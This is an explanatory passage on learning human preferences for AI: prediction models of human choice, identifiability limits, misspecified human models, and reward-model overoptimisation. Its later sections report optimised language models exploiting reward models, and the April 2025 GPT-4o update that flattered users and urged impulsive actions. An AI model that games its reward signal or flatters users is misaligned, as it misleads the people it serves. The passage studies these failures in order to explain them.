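Machine learning's advantage within a domain extends beyond gambles. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists bargaining outcomes and people's future jobs and wages among the things that algorithms now predict better than classic economic models. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test on strategic games, in which the result of a choice also depends on what another person does.

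In each game, two players choose between two options without seeing the other's choice. The dataset has 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people in 2,416 games, counting each game twice, once from each player's side. Participants faced a new opponent in each game and got no feedback between games, so the data show how people approach an unfamiliar game.

Suppose option A gives you 10 points whatever the other player does. Option B gives you 30 if she plays C and nothing if she plays D, and D is always better for her. In the classical solution, the Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best response to the other's, so she plays D and you play A. A "level-1" player instead treats the opponent's choice as random, expects an average of 15 points from B, and picks it. A level-2 player assumes that the opponent reasons at level 1, and so on.

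Zhu and colleagues scored each model on a scale where random play is 0% and an unconstrained neural network is 100%. The Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model that combined level-1 reasoning, risk aversion, and noisy choice scored 82%. Its noise rule is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added parameter for how consistently a person picks the better option, and this parameter has the same value in every game. When neural networks set the depth of reasoning, the noise, and the player's beliefs about the opponent's noise separately for each game, the score rose to 97%, or 96% with the depth fixed at level 2. As with gambles, the theory's structure needed little change, but the way its parameters vary with the situation had to be learned from data.

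Most of the variation that mattered was in the noise in players' own choices, which were less consistent in games that were harder to work out. The researchers built an index of difficulty from features of the payoffs, such as how many steps of reasoning a game requires. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure of their choices, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

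Any system that infers preferences using Boltzmann rationality with a fixed level of noise will make errors when people choose less consistently in difficult decisions. If a person's consistency halves in a difficult decision, she will pick an option worth two points more than the alternative 73% of the time. In an easy decision, she would pick an option worth one point more at the same rate. A system that ignores difficulty will therefore estimate her preference at half its actual strength.

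### One model for 160 experiments

The models so far each predict one kind of decision. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, July 2025) presents Centaur, which predicts behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. The team wrote out 160 experiments as text, including everything each participant saw and did, and trained a language model to predict the participants' responses. The data cover 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices in tasks on memory, learning, planning and decision-making. The team started with Llama 3.1, left its 70 billion parameters unchanged, and trained additional parameters equal to 0.15% of that number, which took about five days on a single processor.

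Researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen and compared it with 14 cognitive and statistical models that specialists had developed for particular tasks, including a version of prospect theory. Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's actual response, and 0.56 to 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments they covered.

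The way the specialised models were fitted favoured Centaur in the comparison. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for each specialised model to all training participants, then applied it to new people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to each person, so this procedure puts the models at a disadvantage. Centaur can adjust to a cautious or an impatient person because its input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session. This difference may explain part of its lead.

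Centaur also did well in situations outside its training data. As a reference, random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

| New situation | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar two-stage learning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar choice task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

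In contrast to the results of Andrews and colleagues, the flexible model here transfers well and the theory in the second row does little better than chance. But the random forest learned only from lotteries, whereas Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and even without extra training it clearly beat the specialised model on the three-option task. The evidence that theory transfers better therefore applies to algorithms trained from scratch, and may not extend to large language models.

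### The critics of Centaur

Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices well but doubt that it does so by understanding the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University altered the descriptions of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They removed the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an order always to answer "J" in another, and removed everything except the participant's responses in a third. Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two tasks in the third. The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of responses, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, and doesn't really understand the task.

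The model's predictions did become significantly worse in all three conditions, so it was making some use of the instructions. The test with the false instruction is also weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because participants never saw that instruction and their recorded choices were of other letters, so a good predictor has reason to disregard it. The third condition is harder to dismiss. If a list of bare responses is enough to beat a specialised model, a good score is weak evidence, at least on those tasks, that a model has captured how people think.

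Namazova and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Centaur predicts each response from a real person's earlier responses, and they wanted to know what it would do without them. Their main example is a task with two options, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the two probabilities swap without warning. Suppose a person chooses the first option for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but it will never switch options if it generates all the choices itself.

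When Centaur played this game on its own, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. The untrained Llama predicted less accurately but behaved more like someone who learns. The team measured accuracy on choices simulated by a standard learning model, not on human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must discover a rule that changes from time to time, Centaur made far more errors than people do. A specialised model beat it at both prediction and imitation. Centaur's training data did not include this test.

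In the original paper, Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play by itself in three tasks, including the "horizon task", which Namazova and colleagues also used. In this task, people explore more when they have more choices left, because what they learn will be useful for longer. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour did not depend on the number of remaining choices the way people's does. The teams used different measures, and a model can match people's average reward without matching their pattern of choices, but the findings on exploration are still hard to reconcile.

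This weakness matters for a system that acts on a person's behalf. An assistant with months of records of someone ordering the same lunch can predict tomorrow's order by repeating today's. To be useful, it should also predict that she would change her order if the restaurant's quality dropped, but her past orders contain no example of that.

Critics also object that predicting choices does not explain them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model faced no severe tests, behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways, and would offer little insight even if it behaved like a person. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-stage learning task without training them on it. The difference between Centaur's fit and that of some of these models was not statistically significant.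 The team argues that because the models have different histories, a good fit can't show that any of them works the way a human mind does.

Binz and colleagues give an example of how Centaur can help explain choices as well as predict them. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, recommended each. The researchers gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people count recommendations and follow the best expert when the counts are tied. As a formula, this rule had a misfit score of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In each, the person had picked the product with fewer recommendations but the support of a better expert. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of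 counting recommendations and following the best expert, the misfit fell to 71.7.

The final model is short. It takes a weighted average of two strategies, one that counts the experts recommending each product and one that gives better experts more weight. Suppose the best expert recommends one product, while the second and third recommend the other. Counting gives scores of 1 and 2. The second strategy halves the weight with each step down the ranking, so it gives 1 and 0.75. If σ is the weight on the second strategy, a person tends to choose the first product when σ is above 0.8. A psychologist can test this claim, and a user could dispute it. The researchers used Centaur to find the choices they had failed to explain, much as Peterson and colleagues used the unconstrained network, but Centaur did not supply the explanation.

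### From gambles to an assistant's answers

None of these experiments asked people to judge a chatbot's answers, and their accuracy figures can't be compared directly with those of reward models. Peterson and colleagues counted how often a model predicted the majority's choice. Reward models usually have to predict individual judgements, so disagreement between people limits how accurate any model can be.

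The participants also had an easier task than someone who rates answers. A person choosing between gambles is told the payoffs and probabilities, and might receive the money. A worker who compares two medical answers may not know which is correct, and usually loses nothing by choosing the worse one. The worker's choice depends on beliefs and effort as well as preferences. Zhu and colleagues caution that their games have a similar limitation, because people outside the laboratory often don't know the outcomes or what the other person intends.

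Centaur is closer to RLHF because it works from text, but its training data come mostly from learning and decision tasks, and its participants are largely from rich Western countries. Expected utility theory, prospect theory and BEAST can't predict which of two essays someone will prefer until a neural network or a person has converted the essays into outcomes and probabilities.

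## Telling preferences apart from mistakes

A man buys cake whenever the café has some, and fruit when it doesn't. He may like cake best, or he may be on a diet and give in whenever he sees cake. His receipts would be the same either way, but an assistant that does his shopping should buy cake if he likes it best and fruit if he is dieting.

Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do from their beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer those beliefs and goals from what people did. Even a perfect forecast of the man's purchases would not show the assistant which ones he would rather not have made.

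### One policy, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how many explanations fit the same behaviour. They divide a person's policy, π, into a reward function, R, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", p, which turns wants into actions:

p(R) = π

The planner is a human model that contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and errors. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For the man in the café, at least four pairs fit:

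| What he wants | How he chooses | What the assistant should buy |
|---|---|---|
| Cake more than fruit | Always takes what he wants most | Cake |
| Fruit more than cake | Always takes what he wants least | Fruit |
| Nothing | Follows the rule "cake if there is any, otherwise fruit" | Either |
| To lose weight | Chooses sensibly until he sees cake | Fruit |

The paper constructs a rational, an anti-rational and a rule-following explanation for any policy. The rational person gets a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner gives the anti-rational person, who behaves identically. The rule follower's reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces the policy whatever the reward is. Since that planner would produce the same policy with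 any other reward function, behaviour alone can't rule out any set of preferences.

Acting cautiously doesn't protect an assistant from large losses either. Whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy and how the world works, so further watching would teach it nothing. More observation can solve milder problems. For example, if the observer can't tell whether a rational man visits a café for the cake or for the company, it can see whether he also visits a café that has no cake. This kind of test can't rule out the anti-rational explanation, because that explanation predicts the same behaviour as the rational one in every café.

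When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The rule-following explanation is hardly longer than that program, since it adds only a reward of zero. A preference for simplicity therefore favours this explanation. Simplicity also doesn't help to tell a person's true wants from their opposites, because reversing them adds only two minus signs.

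The realistic explanation is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of every such bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this requires information beyond the policy. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Counting running time as well as length does not change the result.

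Nobody believes the man in the café is perfectly anti-rational. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. But the theorem applies to human observers too, so they must be relying on shared assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. The paper calls these "normative assumptions". RLHF relies on such an assumption, that the answer a worker picked is probably better. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, but it also rules out people who may well exist, such as the dieter who gives in every time.

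Evidence other than behaviour can help tell preferences apart from mistakes. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. The cards make four tens unlikely, but her opponent, Bob, is betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. These exactly opposite preferences lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would show whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. If she were human, someone would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain.

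### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, raised the problem in 2015. He imagined a system with unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task was to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

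Christiano argues that if an AI system only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. To do better than the expert, the system has to drop the expert's mistakes and keep everything else. Greater accuracy doesn't help identify the mistakes, since a perfectly accurate model reproduces them all. Identifying them requires an error model, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Normal machine learning can't supply one, because two error models that predict the same choices get the same score.

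Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks. Drivers going from one place to another behave roughly rationally, and a simple model of random error is good enough. He doubted such a model would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain. He also thought the question of what a human brain optimises might turn out to be ill-defined in cognitive science. The most principled answer may be reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue.

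This worry also applies to a promising theory of human error. Under "resource rationality", which Ho and Griffiths recommend to engineers, people maximise expected utility within the limits of their time and mental capacity. Many biases are then sensible shortcuts, and engineers can use the theory to identify which choices a person would change with more time to think. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such work might provide a principled planner, but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases by the environments in which people evolved assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

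### When the human model is wrong

Defenders of theory can reply that someone has to supply the missing assumptions, and that they at least state theirs. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, for example, Tan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who look only a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. With this model, their system can infer what someone was trying to do even from actions that failed.

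But an assistant with a wrong model of human behavior can infer the wrong preferences. If it assumes that the man in the café makes only random mistakes, it will conclude after a hundred slices of cake that he loves cake. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in a human model are harmless. The analysis assumes that the system has unlimited data and settles on a reward function that fits the data under its human model.

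| Model the system assumes | How the person really differs | What the system can still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Noise at a different level, but the same in every situation | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any other pattern of errors, as long as she takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | Which policies are best |
| Perfect rationality | Any difference at all | Nothing guaranteed |
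| Any common model | A different discount rate | Nothing guaranteed |
| Any common model | Different beliefs about what actions lead to | Nothing guaranteed |

The second row favors Boltzmann rationality. Even if a system ignores the extra noise that Zhu and colleagues found in difficult decisions, it can still identify the best action despite many occasional mistakes, provided that the best action is always the most common one. This condition fails when a mistake is habitual, as with the dieter who gives in, because the mistake is then the most common action.

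In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In 2022, they had presumed that if the assumed rate was close to the true one, the inferred reward would lead to similar behaviour.

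Suppose a woman values a reward one step away at 0.94 of an immediate one, but the system assumes 0.95. In addition to what she really wants, the system might attribute to her a bonus of 950 points for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. (If she stays longer, she loses 50 points for each extra step.) At a rate of 0.95, the later penalty is worth 950 points when she enters, so it cancels the bonus, and nothing she does can be evidence against either. At her own rate, the penalty is worth only 940, so each visit to the kitchen seems to be worth 10 points to her. If the things she really wants are worth a point or two, those 10 points will outweigh them. A smaller error in the rate doesn't remove the problem, since the bonus and penalty could be larger.

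Wrong assumptions about what the person believes about the world can do the same damage. Skalse and Abate also show that no human model whose predictions vary smoothly with the reward can guarantee a good result when the observed behaviour differs slightly from those predictions. For example, under Boltzmann rationality, a woman whose utility for tea is 0.02 higher than her utility for coffee picks tea 50.5% of the time. With the opposite preference she would pick it 49.5% of the time, so a tiny error in the human model could reverse the conclusion. In this example the mistake would hardly matter to her, but the paper's measure doesn't account for how strongly people care, so it counts the mistake as a complete reversal.

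### How bad the errors are in practice

These theorems describe what can go wrong rather than what usually happens. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first showed a similar worst case, in which a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very wrong reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely.

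They then identified a condition under which the error stays in proportion. Let θ be the numbers that describe what the person wants, and θ̃ the system's estimate of them. Their bound is:

expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how far the person's action probabilities differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if making chocolate more rewarding has led a person to prefer it to vanilla, making it even more rewarding never switches her back. When the condition holds, halving D halves the bound on the squared error, so every improvement in the human model is worthwhile.

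For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues show that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate. This seems to contradict the kitchen example, but Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes invented bonuses and penalties that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, though they note that some of their own negative results might disappear if the system considered only a limited set of reward functions. The harm from a wrong discount rate therefore depends on how much the designer already knows about what people can want.

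Hong and colleagues assumed much of this knowledge in their experiments. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers built the goal of landing on the pad into the system, so it had to infer only the pad's position. Its estimate improved steadily as the team made its model of the players more like the real ones. This is encouraging for theorists who want to refine their models, but people's preferences generally involve far more than one unknown number.

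There is further evidence that better models of people help systems learn human preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong ones could cause large errors, which shrank as the models improved. Hong and colleagues report that Chan's team also found that a system which knows what kind of mistake a person makes can learn more from her than from someone who makes none. Mistakes can be informative because they may depend on what the person cares about. For example, a man who always takes a long detour around a puddle reveals more about his dislike of wet feet than a man who calmly steps past it.

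### What people judge when they compare two behaviours

Misspecification affects learning from comparisons too. Developers who train robots or game-playing agents this way often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The standard human model assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which for tasks without chance events is:

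regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50-50 split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

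Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 human preferences between clips of a task on a grid. The regret model had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. With these losses, the probability assigned to the person's answer is typically about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Neither model predicts individual judgements well, and the gap between them looks small.

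The gap matters more for the reward a system learns. If people prefer the clip that shows progress towards the goal, a system that uses the standard model can fit this preference only by assigning reward to the steps towards the goal as well as to reaching it. In chess, it could learn that capturing the queen is good in itself, although the player wants the capture only because it helps her win. Knox and colleagues found that agents trained with the regret model tended to behave more as people wanted. They also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to identify the best behaviour, but that unlimited preferences based on summed rewards sometimes are not, for example when each clip lasts a single step.

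The two models make the same predictions when both clips start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt roughly meet these conditions, if nothing happens after the answer. The choice of model should therefore matter more for unfinished work, such as the early steps of a long task.

The regret model makes its own strong assumption that people can recognise good decisions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A woman wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it goes left. A system that uses the regret model and knows the grid's true layout will conclude that she wants something on the left.

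Their alternative keeps the sum of rewards and adds the person's own estimate of what will follow, even if that estimate is wrong. The system learns the estimate and the reward separately, so it can attribute the woman's choice to a false hope about the left-hand side and still learn that she wants the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's goals if she compares clips by what she imagines will happen next. They avoid the impossibility result by assuming that all of her mistakes are mistaken beliefs, which excludes mistakes people make knowingly, such as a dieter eating cake when he knows exactly what it does to his weight.

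### Learning people's biases from data

A system could learn how people go wrong instead of assuming it. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, using a neural network and simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. Because of the impossibility result, they needed further assumptions. They assumed that a person has the same biases in many similar tasks, and that either the system knows what the person wants in some of them or the person is close to rational.

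If the assistant knows that the man in the café wants to lose weight, it can learn from his purchases how he behaves around temptation and apply this to his other choices. If it doesn't know his goal, it can start with a network that imitates a nearly rational person and adjust the network to fit the data. The network is then unlikely to end up at the anti-rational explanation.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the team found that this approximation lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They concluded that systems will need some knowledge of human biases built in, at least for the foreseeable future. That loss may well have shrunk as networks have improved, but better networks would still need the assumptions, since the data could not supply them.

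### Asking people what they want

Supporters of learning from data can reply that people also talk about their choices. The man in the café can say that he is on a diet, explain that he bought the cake because he was tired, and ask the assistant not to let it happen again. Language models are trained on many conversations in which people say what they want, admit mistakes and judge what others really want. They may have learned the shared normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, without anyone writing them down as a theory.

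The theorem also applies to what people say, because speaking is behaviour. Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say, and the system in his argument can ask questions. A man who follows a fixed rule could say "I'm on a diet" because saying it is part of the rule. To learn from his words, a system has to assume that people are usually sincere and know something about what they want. This assumption is much weaker than expected utility maximisation, and everyone relies on it in daily life. For practical purposes, it is enough to dismiss the anti-rational explanation.

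It does less to settle ordinary conflicts between what a person says and does, or between two things the person says. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between certain gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system that learns from such people has to treat either the earlier or the later answer as the mistake. Developers could trust what people say after reflection, but that is another normative assumption, and they would have to decide how much reflection is enough and who supplies the arguments.

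Language models also seem to have an implicit theory of how people choose. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues, including Peterson and Griffiths, compared several models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human decisions. When the models predicted or simulated people's choices, they treated people as more rational than they are, giving answers closer to maximising expected payoff than the real choices were. When the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their conclusions were very similar to those of people, who also tend to assume that others act rationally.

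Newer models, or models trained on human choices as Centaur was, may do better. But the finding suggests that a model trained on human text can pick up the human habit of assuming that choices are deliberate. Such a model might conclude that the man in the café loves cake unless he told it otherwise. He can correct the model because he knows he is giving in, but a user who accepts a false medical answer doesn't know it is false, so they won't complain or correct it.

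## What happens when a learned preference model is optimised

A user who believes a false medical answer adds one misleading judgement to the data. Training can turn a few such errors into a system's normal behaviour, because it increases the frequency of answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

Suppose the answers in a training set run from 50 to 300 words, and workers usually preferred the longer ones because they contained more information. A reward model may learn that longer is better, and within that range it will predict the workers' choices well. A language model trained to maximise its score will write longer answers, which at first are also better. At 2,000 words the score is still rising, although the extra length stopped helping readers long before. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being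 a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Tracking this effect with real people would take many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each one.

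They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far a system had moved from its starting point, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the optimised system gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and it grows as the two differ. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R, counted from its starting level, followed these formulas:

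- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β reflects how fast the climb turns into a fall. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.3 (invented values), the gold score peaks at d = 1.67, which corresponds to picking the best of about 43 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 3.33, or the best of about 180,000. Halving β would double both the highest gold score and the distance at which it occurs.

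Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. Their formula for reinforcement learning also describes methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula fits the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

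Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, such as the 2,000-word ones, for which the learned connection between score and quality no longer holds. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score were the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, under fairly mild assumptions each extra point of score would still bring half a point of real improvement, so the noise would slow the gain but not reverse it.

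### What more data and larger reward models repair

In these experiments, β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, so a developer could optimise further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. Collecting new labels during training should also help, because the reward model is then trained on the answers the system has started to give. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score.

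As a safeguard, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original language model. In this set-up, the penalty did less than expected. It worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score reached at any given distance from the original model, though the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons, and the system may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, then the largest gain grows roughly as

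√(the smaller of log M and K)

A simple model assumes that the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The system's expected score therefore can't exceed that of the best of 2M draws, which is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. This bound is 3.7σ for 1,000 draws and 5.3σ for a million. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data contain no more information for further optimisation to use.

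Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%, so these data hardly distinguish the two forms, although tests on the larger reward models favoured the square root. Returns diminish fast under both. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and raising it another 40% would take tens of billions of comparisons.

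This is a discouraging forecast for the data view, but it comes from a model in which knowing one answer's score doesn't help predict another's. Neural networks are useful because they generalise from the answers they have seen. The theory accounts for this only through a single constant for how much comparisons on one prompt help with others. The experiments selected among answers that a fixed language model had already written. The team leaves training a model and testing the law on human preferences to future work.

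### Judges that reason before they answer

Some newer reward models are language models that compare two answers and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges on short stories. Their gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes, labelled pairs of stories for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge then repeatedly picked the better of two new stories to train a language model to write.

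The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model gave higher ratings to the writer trained with a judge that gave only a verdict. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result. Even among reasoning judges, accuracy was a poor guide to how good the resulting writer would be. Training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than training with a later version of the same judge, which was 82.3% accurate.

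The writer's size also affected when its ratings peaked. Under a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, writers with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion writer peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion writer near step 130. The largest writer reached the highest peak but lost part of that gain as training continued. Under verdict-only judges, larger writers did better, and the largest was still setting its best ratings near the end. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not establish a mechanism.

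In 2022, Gao's team found that a larger language model peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one. They compared only two sizes, and they measured distance rather than counting training steps as the newer study does, so the results don't contradict each other outright. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model that is safe to optimise with one language model will be safe with a stronger one.

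Larger judges helped here too. The five best ratings of a 4-billion-parameter writer averaged 1467 with a verdict-only judge of the same size and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated writer would win about 72% of comparisons with the other.

These ratings all come from the gold model. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories sampled at the writer's peak began with the same line, which a human reader would soon notice. When the team had a different large language model compare 80 pairs of stories, the writers trained by verdict-only judges won 42, close to an even split. A gold model is also a learned model with faults, and a system can be over-optimised against it too. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

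### Errors that more data do not average out

In one test, Aouad and colleagues replaced the gold model's deterministic labels with labels drawn at random under the Bradley–Terry model. This changed about a third of the 300,000 labels, but the gain followed nearly the same curve because random errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove errors that all favour the same kind of answer. Suppose a frank answer is worth one point more to users than a flattering one, but flattery adds 1.5 points to how good an answer seems. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users will pick the flattering answer 62% of the time. The observed share will typically be within five percentage points of this figure after 100 comparisons, and within a twentieth of a percentage point after a million. The extra data therefore strengthen the evidence for the reward model's mistaken ranking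 of flattery above frankness.

Something like this happened to OpenAI when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

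OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations of the GPT‑4o update, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

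The checks before release did not stop the update. Its scores on standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, which reward flattery in a trial as they do in training.

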